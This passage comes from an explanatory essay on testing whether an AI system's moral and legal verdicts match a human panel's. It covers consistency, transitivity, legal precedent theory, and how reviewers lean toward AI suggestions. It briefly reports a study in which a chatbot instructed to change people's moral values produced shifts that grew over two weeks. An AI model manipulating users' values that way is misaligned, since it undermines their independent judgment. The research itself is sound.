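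Training cut the order flips by more than half. If people's verdicts don't depend on the order, that lowers the minimum error on the ambiguous dilemmas from about 7% to about 3%, but the actual error could have risen or fallen. On the fables, accuracy against the answer key fell by 3.1 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8). A model can therefore become more consistent and less accurate at the same time, though accuracy against an answer key is evidence of correctness rather than fidelity to a panel.

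The gain also did not carry over to other kinds of consistency. Training barely changed how often the model sided with each party in turn when that party was the narrator. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues count siding with the narrator as a failure of validity, but a model that does this for both parties also contradicts itself. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. The experiment used one small model and trained it once in each setup, though two variants of the training both produced fewer order flips and lower accuracy on the fables.

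Psychologists distinguish reliability, whether a test gives stable results, from validity, whether it measures what it is supposed to. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, examined both by giving 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. When the researchers reworded the questions, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 Americans. The models were less consistent when the researchers reversed the answer options, and one small model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

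Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users. The sexism and racism scores correlated negatively with behaviour, so models that appeared less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave worse in the tasks. The comparison covered only 16 models, so the correlations are imprecise. Still, a system could similarly give stable answers to questions about the panel's principles while reaching its verdicts on cases some other way.

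### Rankings without circles

Someone who considers A worse than B, and B worse than C, should also consider A worse than C. Choices that follow this pattern are called transitive, and a tester can check for transitivity without knowing which ranking is right.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed five models pairs of one-sentence wrongs and asked which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety, which makes 21 pairs. The researchers repeated the 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, for a total of 60 sets across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model and compared each set with three standards:

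| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking fits, and in every pair the higher-ranked wrong gets at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking fits, and in every pair the higher-ranked wrong gets at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| The probabilities could come from picking at random among several rankings | 13 of 60 |

The first result, 36 of 60, is far above chance. If the model flipped a coin for each of the 21 pairs, only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 equally likely patterns would be transitive, or about one in 400.

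However, the rankings were unstable. Swapping the order within each pair changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. A program that always picks the first option can pass the transitivity test if the tester presents every pair in the order of a single list. Its ranking will match the list, and will reverse when the pairs are swapped. Wasson and colleagues point out that people's moral choices also shift with order and framing. They ran all five models without reasoning, and even the most stable, GPT-5.2, is no longer current.

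Averaging can also make a model seem more orderly than it is. After the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met both the first and the third standards. All four put physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, as most participants in an earlier human study did. But for at least three of them, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking in any single set, so a tester who saw only the averages would have wrongly concluded that these models had a stable, human-like ranking.

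A perfectly stable ranking may still be wrong. Seven wrongs can be ranked in 5,040 ways, all of them transitive. Even the exact reverse of the judges' ranking passes the transitivity test, though it disagrees with them on all 21 pairs.

A system can predict a majority's judgments correctly without being transitive. Suppose 9 panel members rank three wrongs, from worst to least bad, as A, B, C, while 8 rank them B, C, A and 8 rank them C, A, B. Each member's ranking is transitive, but 17 members consider A worse than B, 17 consider B worse than C, and 16 consider C worse than A. This is Condorcet's paradox, and a system that predicts this panel's majorities perfectly will fail the transitivity test.

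### Fit with the decided cases

The checks so far ignore what the panel has decided. Researchers in AI and law have an exact way to examine whether a system that also respects all the panel's decisions must be close to what the panel would say. They use the theory of precedential constraint, which John Horty introduced in 2011. In its simplest form, the theory treats a case as a list of factors, each favouring one side. A decided case forces the same result in a new case if the new case has all the factors that favoured the winner and no factors for the loser beyond those in the decided case. A set of decisions is consistent if no decision goes against a result that another one forces.

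Suppose a company sues a rival for copying a secret recipe and wins. Two new cases then arrive:

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided | The company kept the recipe locked away | Anyone could work it out from the product | Plaintiff won |
| First new case | The same, and the rival bribed an employee | The same | Forced for the plaintiff |
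| Second new case | The same as in the decided case | The same, and the company had described the recipe in an interview | Open |

The first new case is at least as strong for the plaintiff in every respect, so the plaintiff must win. In the second, the interview might or might not have decided the outcome. Suppose one system awards the second case to the plaintiff and another to the defendant.

The first system is consistent because every decision favours the plaintiff, so none of them conflict. The second is also consistent. The new case has an extra factor for the defendant, so the plaintiff's win in the decided case doesn't force a win in the new one. Because the decided case lacks that factor, a win for the defendant in the new case doesn't force one there either. Both systems respect the precedent but disagree about the new case, so at most one gives the verdict the court would give.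 Consistency with the decided cases therefore doesn't guarantee that a system's verdicts match the court's.

The number of consistent extensions grows quickly with the number of open cases. With ten open cases, none of which affects another, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 consistent ways to decide them. Only one of these matches the judges on all ten, and another is wrong on all ten.

Knowing the judges' reasons can settle some of the open cases. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2026) builds on a version of the theory in which the court's stated reason for a decision is also binding. Suppose the company had also made its staff sign secrecy agreements, but the court ruled that locking the recipe away was enough on its own. A later company that locked up its recipe without any agreements would then have to win, although the facts and the result alone would leave its case open.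 The interview case would still be open, because the court has never weighed that factor.

A verdict consistent with the decided cases is sure to match the judges' own only if those cases force that verdict and the judges follow their own precedents. Judges often don't, and *When Precedents Clash* (2024) notes that real collections of legal cases may well contain conflicting decisions. When a tester can describe cases by factors, scoring the cases where precedent forces a verdict separately from those it leaves open is useful. A good score on the forced cases may show only that the system can apply precedents. The open cases test whether it can predict what the judges would decide.

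### Precedents in real data

In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2024), Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues applied the theory to machine-learning datasets, replacing yes-or-no factors with scales. For example, if a 30-year-old with 5 earlier offences counts as high risk, a 24-year-old with 10 must as well. They estimated from the data which direction on each scale favours which label, then counted the cases whose label no other case contradicts.

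| Dataset | Cases | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether defendants reoffended within two years | 5,873 | 8.1% |
| The same, using only age and earlier offences | 1,342 | 4.2% |
| The same, relabelled with a simple rule | 907 | 100% |
| Dutch law on compensation for wrongful acts | 1,024 | 98.6% |
| A fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | 48.5% |

The first dataset comes from records used to study COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. A few unusual people account for most of the inconsistency. For example, a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences reoffended, which "forces" the same label on about 5,000 others. Van Woerkom and colleagues conclude that reoffending doesn't follow precedent, since one person's behaviour doesn't bind anybody else's.

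The relabelled data are perfectly consistent but not faithful to the original labels. Since the researchers removed duplicates, the drop from 1,342 cases to 907 means that 435 combinations of age and earlier offences originally appeared with both labels. The rule gives each combination only one label, so it must contradict at least 435 of the 1,342 original cases, nearly a third.

The welfare data show the opposite problem. Their labels follow a fixed rule without error, but more than half of the cases count as inconsistent. The theory assumes that each feature always favours the same side, but under this rule living close to the hospital helps a claimant whose spouse is an in-patient and hurts one whose spouse is an out-patient. When the researchers removed the features that broke the assumption and relabelled the cases using the remaining conditions, consistency rose to 100%. Features in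 the panel's cases could easily switch sides too. For example, a detailed plan might count in favour of a reply that cites valid law and against one that cites a repealed statute.

Apparent contradictions can also come from missing information. In *A case-based-reasoning analysis of the COMPAS dataset* (2024), van Woerkom and colleagues found that COMPAS's risk scores looked highly inconsistent, but they attribute this to important inputs missing from the dataset. The program's recommendations for how closely to supervise people were highly consistent. Before blaming a system for contradicting a precedent, a tester should check whether the list of factors omits something that distinguishes the two cases.

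### When the judges contradict themselves

Judges sometimes give different answers to equivalent cases, or even to the same case on different days. Suppose the panel's recorded verdicts flip on a share *g* of equivalent pairs and the system's verdicts flip on a share *f*. When only the panel or only the system flips on a pair, exactly one of the system's two verdicts is wrong. This must happen in at least a share |f − g| of the pairs, so the system's error rate is at least |f − g|/2. If the panel flips on 20% of pairs and the system never does, the system is wrong on at least 10% of the verdicts. Equal flip rates don't show that the system matches the panel, because the two may flip on different pairs.

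A faithful system would therefore give two tenants with the same problem different advice whenever the panel would have done so. There are serious reasons to prefer coherence. Courts try to decide similar cases alike because it is fairer and lets people know what to expect. A panel member who refused a reply through inattention presumably doesn't want a machine to repeat the mistake thousands of times.

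Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, go further and argue that alignment with human values requires coherence first, since otherwise it has "a moving target". They asked three small models to reason within a single ethical theory about variations on the same scenario, translated the answers into logical statements, and found contradictions in 78% of comparisons in the worst case. The questions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences may have been reasonable. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact rate, because if a system's verdict changes with the wording, it is hard to say what its values are or whether they match anyone's.

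This is a good argument for removing contradictions that the system introduces, but a weaker one for removing contradictions that come from the judges, because there is usually more than one way to remove them. Suppose the panel refused one reply and allowed another that was worse in every listed respect. The system can restore consistency by allowing the first or refusing the second, but these lead to different policies. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a legal example in which one precedent favours the plaintiff in a new case, another favours the defendant, and the facts alone don't determine which should prevail. A legal system can consider which court was higher or which decision came later. The panel has no higher court, and its later verdicts may differ only because the judges were tired.

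A developer who chooses between the repairs is trying to improve on the panel's judgments, not just predict them. That may be worthwhile, but accuracy on held-out cases can't show that it worked, because every departure from the recorded verdicts counts as an error, even one the panel would welcome. The developer needs evidence that members shown their two conflicting verdicts side by side would withdraw the one the system overruled. If members always withdraw exactly one, random choice would be right half the time, so the system has to do better than that. Members might also stand by both verdicts and point to a difference between the cases that nobody had listed.

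## Asking judges to review the system's verdicts and reasons

Once the chatbot is in use, the tester can show panel members the system's verdict on case 301 and ask whether they accept it. The share of verdicts they accept is the approval rate. In a test on held-out cases, the members instead give blind judgments, answering before they see the system's verdict.

Approval can be measured on any new case, including long replies for which no single answer is right. But approval rates are usually higher than rates of blind agreement. A member who would have refused the reply about withholding rent may still accept a verdict allowing it because they think it is reasonable. People also tend to favour whatever answer they are shown, perhaps because disagreeing takes more effort. An approval rate combines both effects, but only the first reflects what the member thinks about the case.

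### Public review in the case repository

In the last step of Feng and colleagues' process, crowd workers see five replies to each case, including a content warning and a follow-up question. They rate how appropriate each reply is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They also correct the machine-written cases, which are then rated again. Feng and colleagues describe this step but report no results from it.

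The ratings supply decided cases for a system to extend, but they don't test the system by themselves. A tester could have the system pick one of the five replies without access to the ratings, then look up how workers had rated that reply. Since the workers rate all five without knowing which one the system prefers, its choice can't influence their ratings. The ratings also provide a baseline for approval. If workers find three of the five replies appropriate on average, a system that picks at random would get 60% approval.

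*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges who must extend precedents, and discusses the repository at length. Caputo, who has since begun working with the repository's creators, raises two objections to it. Experts choose which details of a case to vary, so details that matter to other people may never come up. And any two cases are alike and unlike in countless ways, so a set of rated cases doesn't determine which similarities a model will rely on when it judges a new one. Workers could therefore be happy with every entry in the repository and still dislike the judgments a system bases on it.

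Caputo would instead have the public choose principles, such as fairness, and have a language model write examples that apply them. Users would say whether each example represents the principle, and could explain their answer. This would reveal more about what people mean by fairness, but it would still test whether they approve of the model's application, because they see it before they judge. Rejections would be more informative than approvals, because if seeing an example inclines people to accept it and they still reject it, the system has probably misunderstood them.

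### Checking a label instead of supplying one

Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, measured how much the form of the question matters. Their task was entity linking, in which software finds names in a text and links each one to a Wikipedia page. The usual test counts a link as correct only if it matches the one a human annotator supplied. Ding and colleagues instead showed the links to crowd workers, who could accept, replace or remove each one, and collected 167,432 of these checks on eight datasets.

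Under the usual test, which counts a link as correct only if it matches the annotator's, the two systems had mediocre precision (the share of their links that are correct). When workers checked the links, precision was nearly perfect on every dataset. Some of the rise is legitimate, because exact matching penalises reasonable links that differ from the annotator's. Some may come from the default effect, people's tendency to accept the option they are given. Accepting was also the easiest choice, because workers who wanted to replace a link had to search for a better one. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

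Ding and colleagues also had workers check the original human labels as if another system had produced them. Workers accepted about 90% of these labels on many datasets and 96.4% on the best one. These rates were often lower than the software's. A panel could do the same by mixing the system's verdicts with verdicts other members gave blind, without saying which is which. This comparison would make the system's acceptance rate easier to interpret. If members accept 91% of both, they find the system's verdicts about as acceptable as a colleague's.

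### How far people lean towards a suggestion

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) came close to directly comparing blind and assisted answers. Annotators tagged 200 quotes from community conversations in New York with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each quote without help, and other groups of five saw GPT-4's suggested tags first. A tag counted if at least three of the five chose it.

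| | Blind | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's tags that the annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with the annotators as the standard | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes tagged "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4's tags were the same in both columns, so its score rose by 32 points only because the people who set the standard had seen its answers. Some of that rise may be deserved. Several themes can fit one quote, and a suggestion can point the annotator to one they missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), for instance, human annotators overlooked a remark that implied the speaker was vegetarian, and a model correctly identified it.

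AI advice affects moral judgments as well as theme tagging. In a 2023 experiment, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, ChatGPT's advice was sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five, and it influenced participants' judgments. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the advice and the adviser. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found across two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, though it didn't affect some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

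People seem more likely to go along with a system's verdict when it gives reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had 165 people judge dilemmas, some of them after hearing answers that went against common moral norms. The answers came from six actors posing as participants, from a supposed AI that gave only verdicts, or from one that added a sentence or two of justification. On an index where lower means more conformity, the averages were 1.12 for the actors, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without them. The result needs replication because the index is confusing. It measures distance from answers derived from a control group that heard no advice, yet Venerina and colleagues treat a smaller distance as more conformity.

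In another of their findings, which doesn't depend on the index, people who heard the actors gave written answers that differed from their spoken ones 56% of the time, compared with 2.6% for those who heard the AI's reasons. A secret ballot should therefore relieve much of the pressure from other panel members, but probably won't remove the influence of the system's verdict.

The influence can also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Their ratings shifted, and the shift was larger two weeks later. A list of verdicts is much less persuasive than such a conversation, but it would still be safer to collect a member's blind answers before asking for any reviews.

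Not every study finds that a model's suggestions strongly influence people's judgments. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), annotators labelled posts for hate speech with and without hints from a model. They agreed with each other about as much with hints (kappa 0.59) as without (0.57). If the hints had strongly influenced everyone, agreement should have risen, as it did in the study by Schroeder and colleagues. But the hints concerned the text and the image separately, not the final label, and the study didn't measure whether labels moved towards the model's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that people follow AI advice too little overall, because they often reject correct advice they disagree with.

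How much reviewers rely on an AI's output probably depends on the task, the people and the effort that disagreement takes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the correct value, and those with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. A panel member reviewing a draft reply might notice a wrong date but miss a misapplied statute.

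### Splitting the panel in half

To measure how much more often judges approve the system's verdicts than reach them independently, the tester can divide the panel at random. Half the members answer the 60 held-out cases blind, and the other half see the system's verdicts and accept or reject each one. Suppose the blind answers match the system 74% of the time and the reviewers accept 91% of its verdicts. Without seeing the verdicts, the reviewers would presumably have disagreed with about 26% of them. They rejected only 9%, nearly two-thirds less than expected.

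The 17-point gap can contain several things:

- tolerance, where members prefer one answer but find the other acceptable too;
- leaning, where members accept a verdict because it is in front of them;
- corrected slips, where the verdict alerts members to something they would have missed;
- chance, including differences between the two halves of the panel.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. With 12 members answering blind and 13 reviewing, the 95% interval for the gap is about 13 to 21 points if every answer is independent. If each member's answers are correlated at 0.05, the interval widens to roughly 9.5 to 24.5 points.

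The split measures the total gap, but it doesn't reveal how much of it is tolerance. For that, the blind half needs one more question. After giving their own verdict, and still without seeing the system's, these members say whether the opposite verdict would also be acceptable. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Blind members' own verdict matches the system's | 74% |
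| Blind members choose the system's verdict or call it acceptable | 83% |
| Reviewers accept the system's verdict | 91% |

Tolerance then accounts for about 9 points, and seeing the verdict accounts for the other 8. Those 8 points could come from members going along with the verdict or from members correcting their own slips. Only the corrected slips are evidence of the system's fidelity, because a member who slipped would give the system's answer on a second look.

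To help tell these apart, the tester can warn reviewers that some verdicts aren't the system's, then show them the opposite of its verdict on some randomly chosen cases. In the example, 17% of blind answers rule out the system's verdict, but only 9% of reviewers reject it, so nearly half of the expected objections are missing. If a similar share of the expected objections to the reversed verdicts is missing, leaning is the likely explanation. If hardly any are missing, reviewers are probably responding to something in the case that the system's verdict helped them notice. This comparison is rough because people are harder to sway on clear cases.

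An operator who needs to know what members would decide should use the 74% figure, but could use the 83% figure if replies only need to be acceptable to members. The 91% figure is the least useful of the three, though it is the only one a simple approval survey would produce.

Asking judges to recheck only their disagreements with the system can raise agreement without anyone noticing. *MM-SCALE* (2026), a benchmark of moral acceptability, asks people to reconfirm a rating whenever it differs from a model's by at least one point. Suppose panel members reconsidered only the 26% of answers that conflicted with the system's, and changed a quarter of them at random. Agreement would rise from 74% to 80.5%, although the system was no better. If they also reconsidered the matching answers, random changes would lower agreement as well as raise it.

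### Comparing reasons as well as verdicts

Members can also review the system's reasons, but a good reason can lead them to approve a verdict they wouldn't have chosen. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. The first chatbot recommended the option that the person's values seemed to favour and appealed to those values. The second recommended the same option but gave different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

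When asked which chatbot they would go to for advice, participants chose the third one most often (40% of the time). Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the opposite one. Still, a tester who shows a verdict and its reasons together can't tell whether judges approve of the verdict or the reasons. It is better to ask about the verdict first, then show the reasons and ask about those.

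Machidon and Centa Strahovnik collected reasons from people and models independently, instead of asking people to approve the models' reasons. They took 500 questions from ETHICS, an existing collection, using 100 from each of five areas. Three people judged each question, and seven models followed similar instructions. In three of the areas, people and models also chose their reasons from fixed lists. For everyday wrongs, for example, they could select any of ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises.

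The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all since superseded, matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of items. Reasons matched less often. Where respondents could select several principles, overlap is the number of principles both selected divided by the number either selected. If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and promise-keeping, the overlap is one-third. The other two rows show how often both gave the same reason.

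| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles behind duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Whether someone deserves something | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

An overlap of 0.35 is close to the 0.42 that two people reach. People often agree on a verdict without agreeing on why, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. In Caputo's example, people may agree that online services should treat children differently from adults but give different reasons, or none. A panel therefore may not have a single set of reasons for a system to match, so it is fair to judge the system by how well the panel's members match one another. By that standard the models, including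 the weaker ones, fell short by only 0.03 to 0.10.

The models also differed from people in a consistent direction, which is better evidence of a real difference. When judging excuses, people most often called them irrelevant to the duty (37.9% of answers), while the strongest models most often called them morally wrong (57.0%). In one item, somebody asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver says no, because the car is stolen. All three people and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong.

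### Why different reasons matter for new cases

The two verdicts matched on the stolen car because the excuse was both irrelevant and an admission of theft. If the driver had borrowed the car instead, someone who thinks the car's origin has nothing to do with the toll would still reject the excuse. If a model rejected it only because stealing is wrong, that reason would no longer apply.

If a panel member refuses replies with feature X and the system refuses replies with feature Y, they disagree on exactly the cases that have one feature but not the other. If such cases make up 4% of the held-out set, agreement is 96%. If a different mix of questions raises that share to 30%, agreement falls to 70%, even though neither the member nor the system has changed.

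This argument assumes that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdicts, which may be false. One participant in Venerina and colleagues' study admitted that the AI had given "something of a hint" but felt the decision was entirely their own. According to Venerina and colleagues, people in the 2023 experiment with ChatGPT also underestimated its influence on them. If people can miss an influence that recent, they may also be wrong about which feature of a case led to their verdict. Models' explanations have the same weakness, and Machidon and Centa Strahovnik say that their comparison covers the reasons people and models express, not what caused their verdicts.

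Stated reasons are still useful for predicting verdicts on other replies. If a member says they refused a reply because the statute it cites is no longer in force, they should allow the same reply when the statute is in force. The tester can write that version, as in a paired test, and collect the member's blind verdict and the system's. If the member still refuses, the stated reason was at best incomplete, even if it was sincere. If the member now allows the reply and the system doesn't, their different reasons have led to different verdicts.
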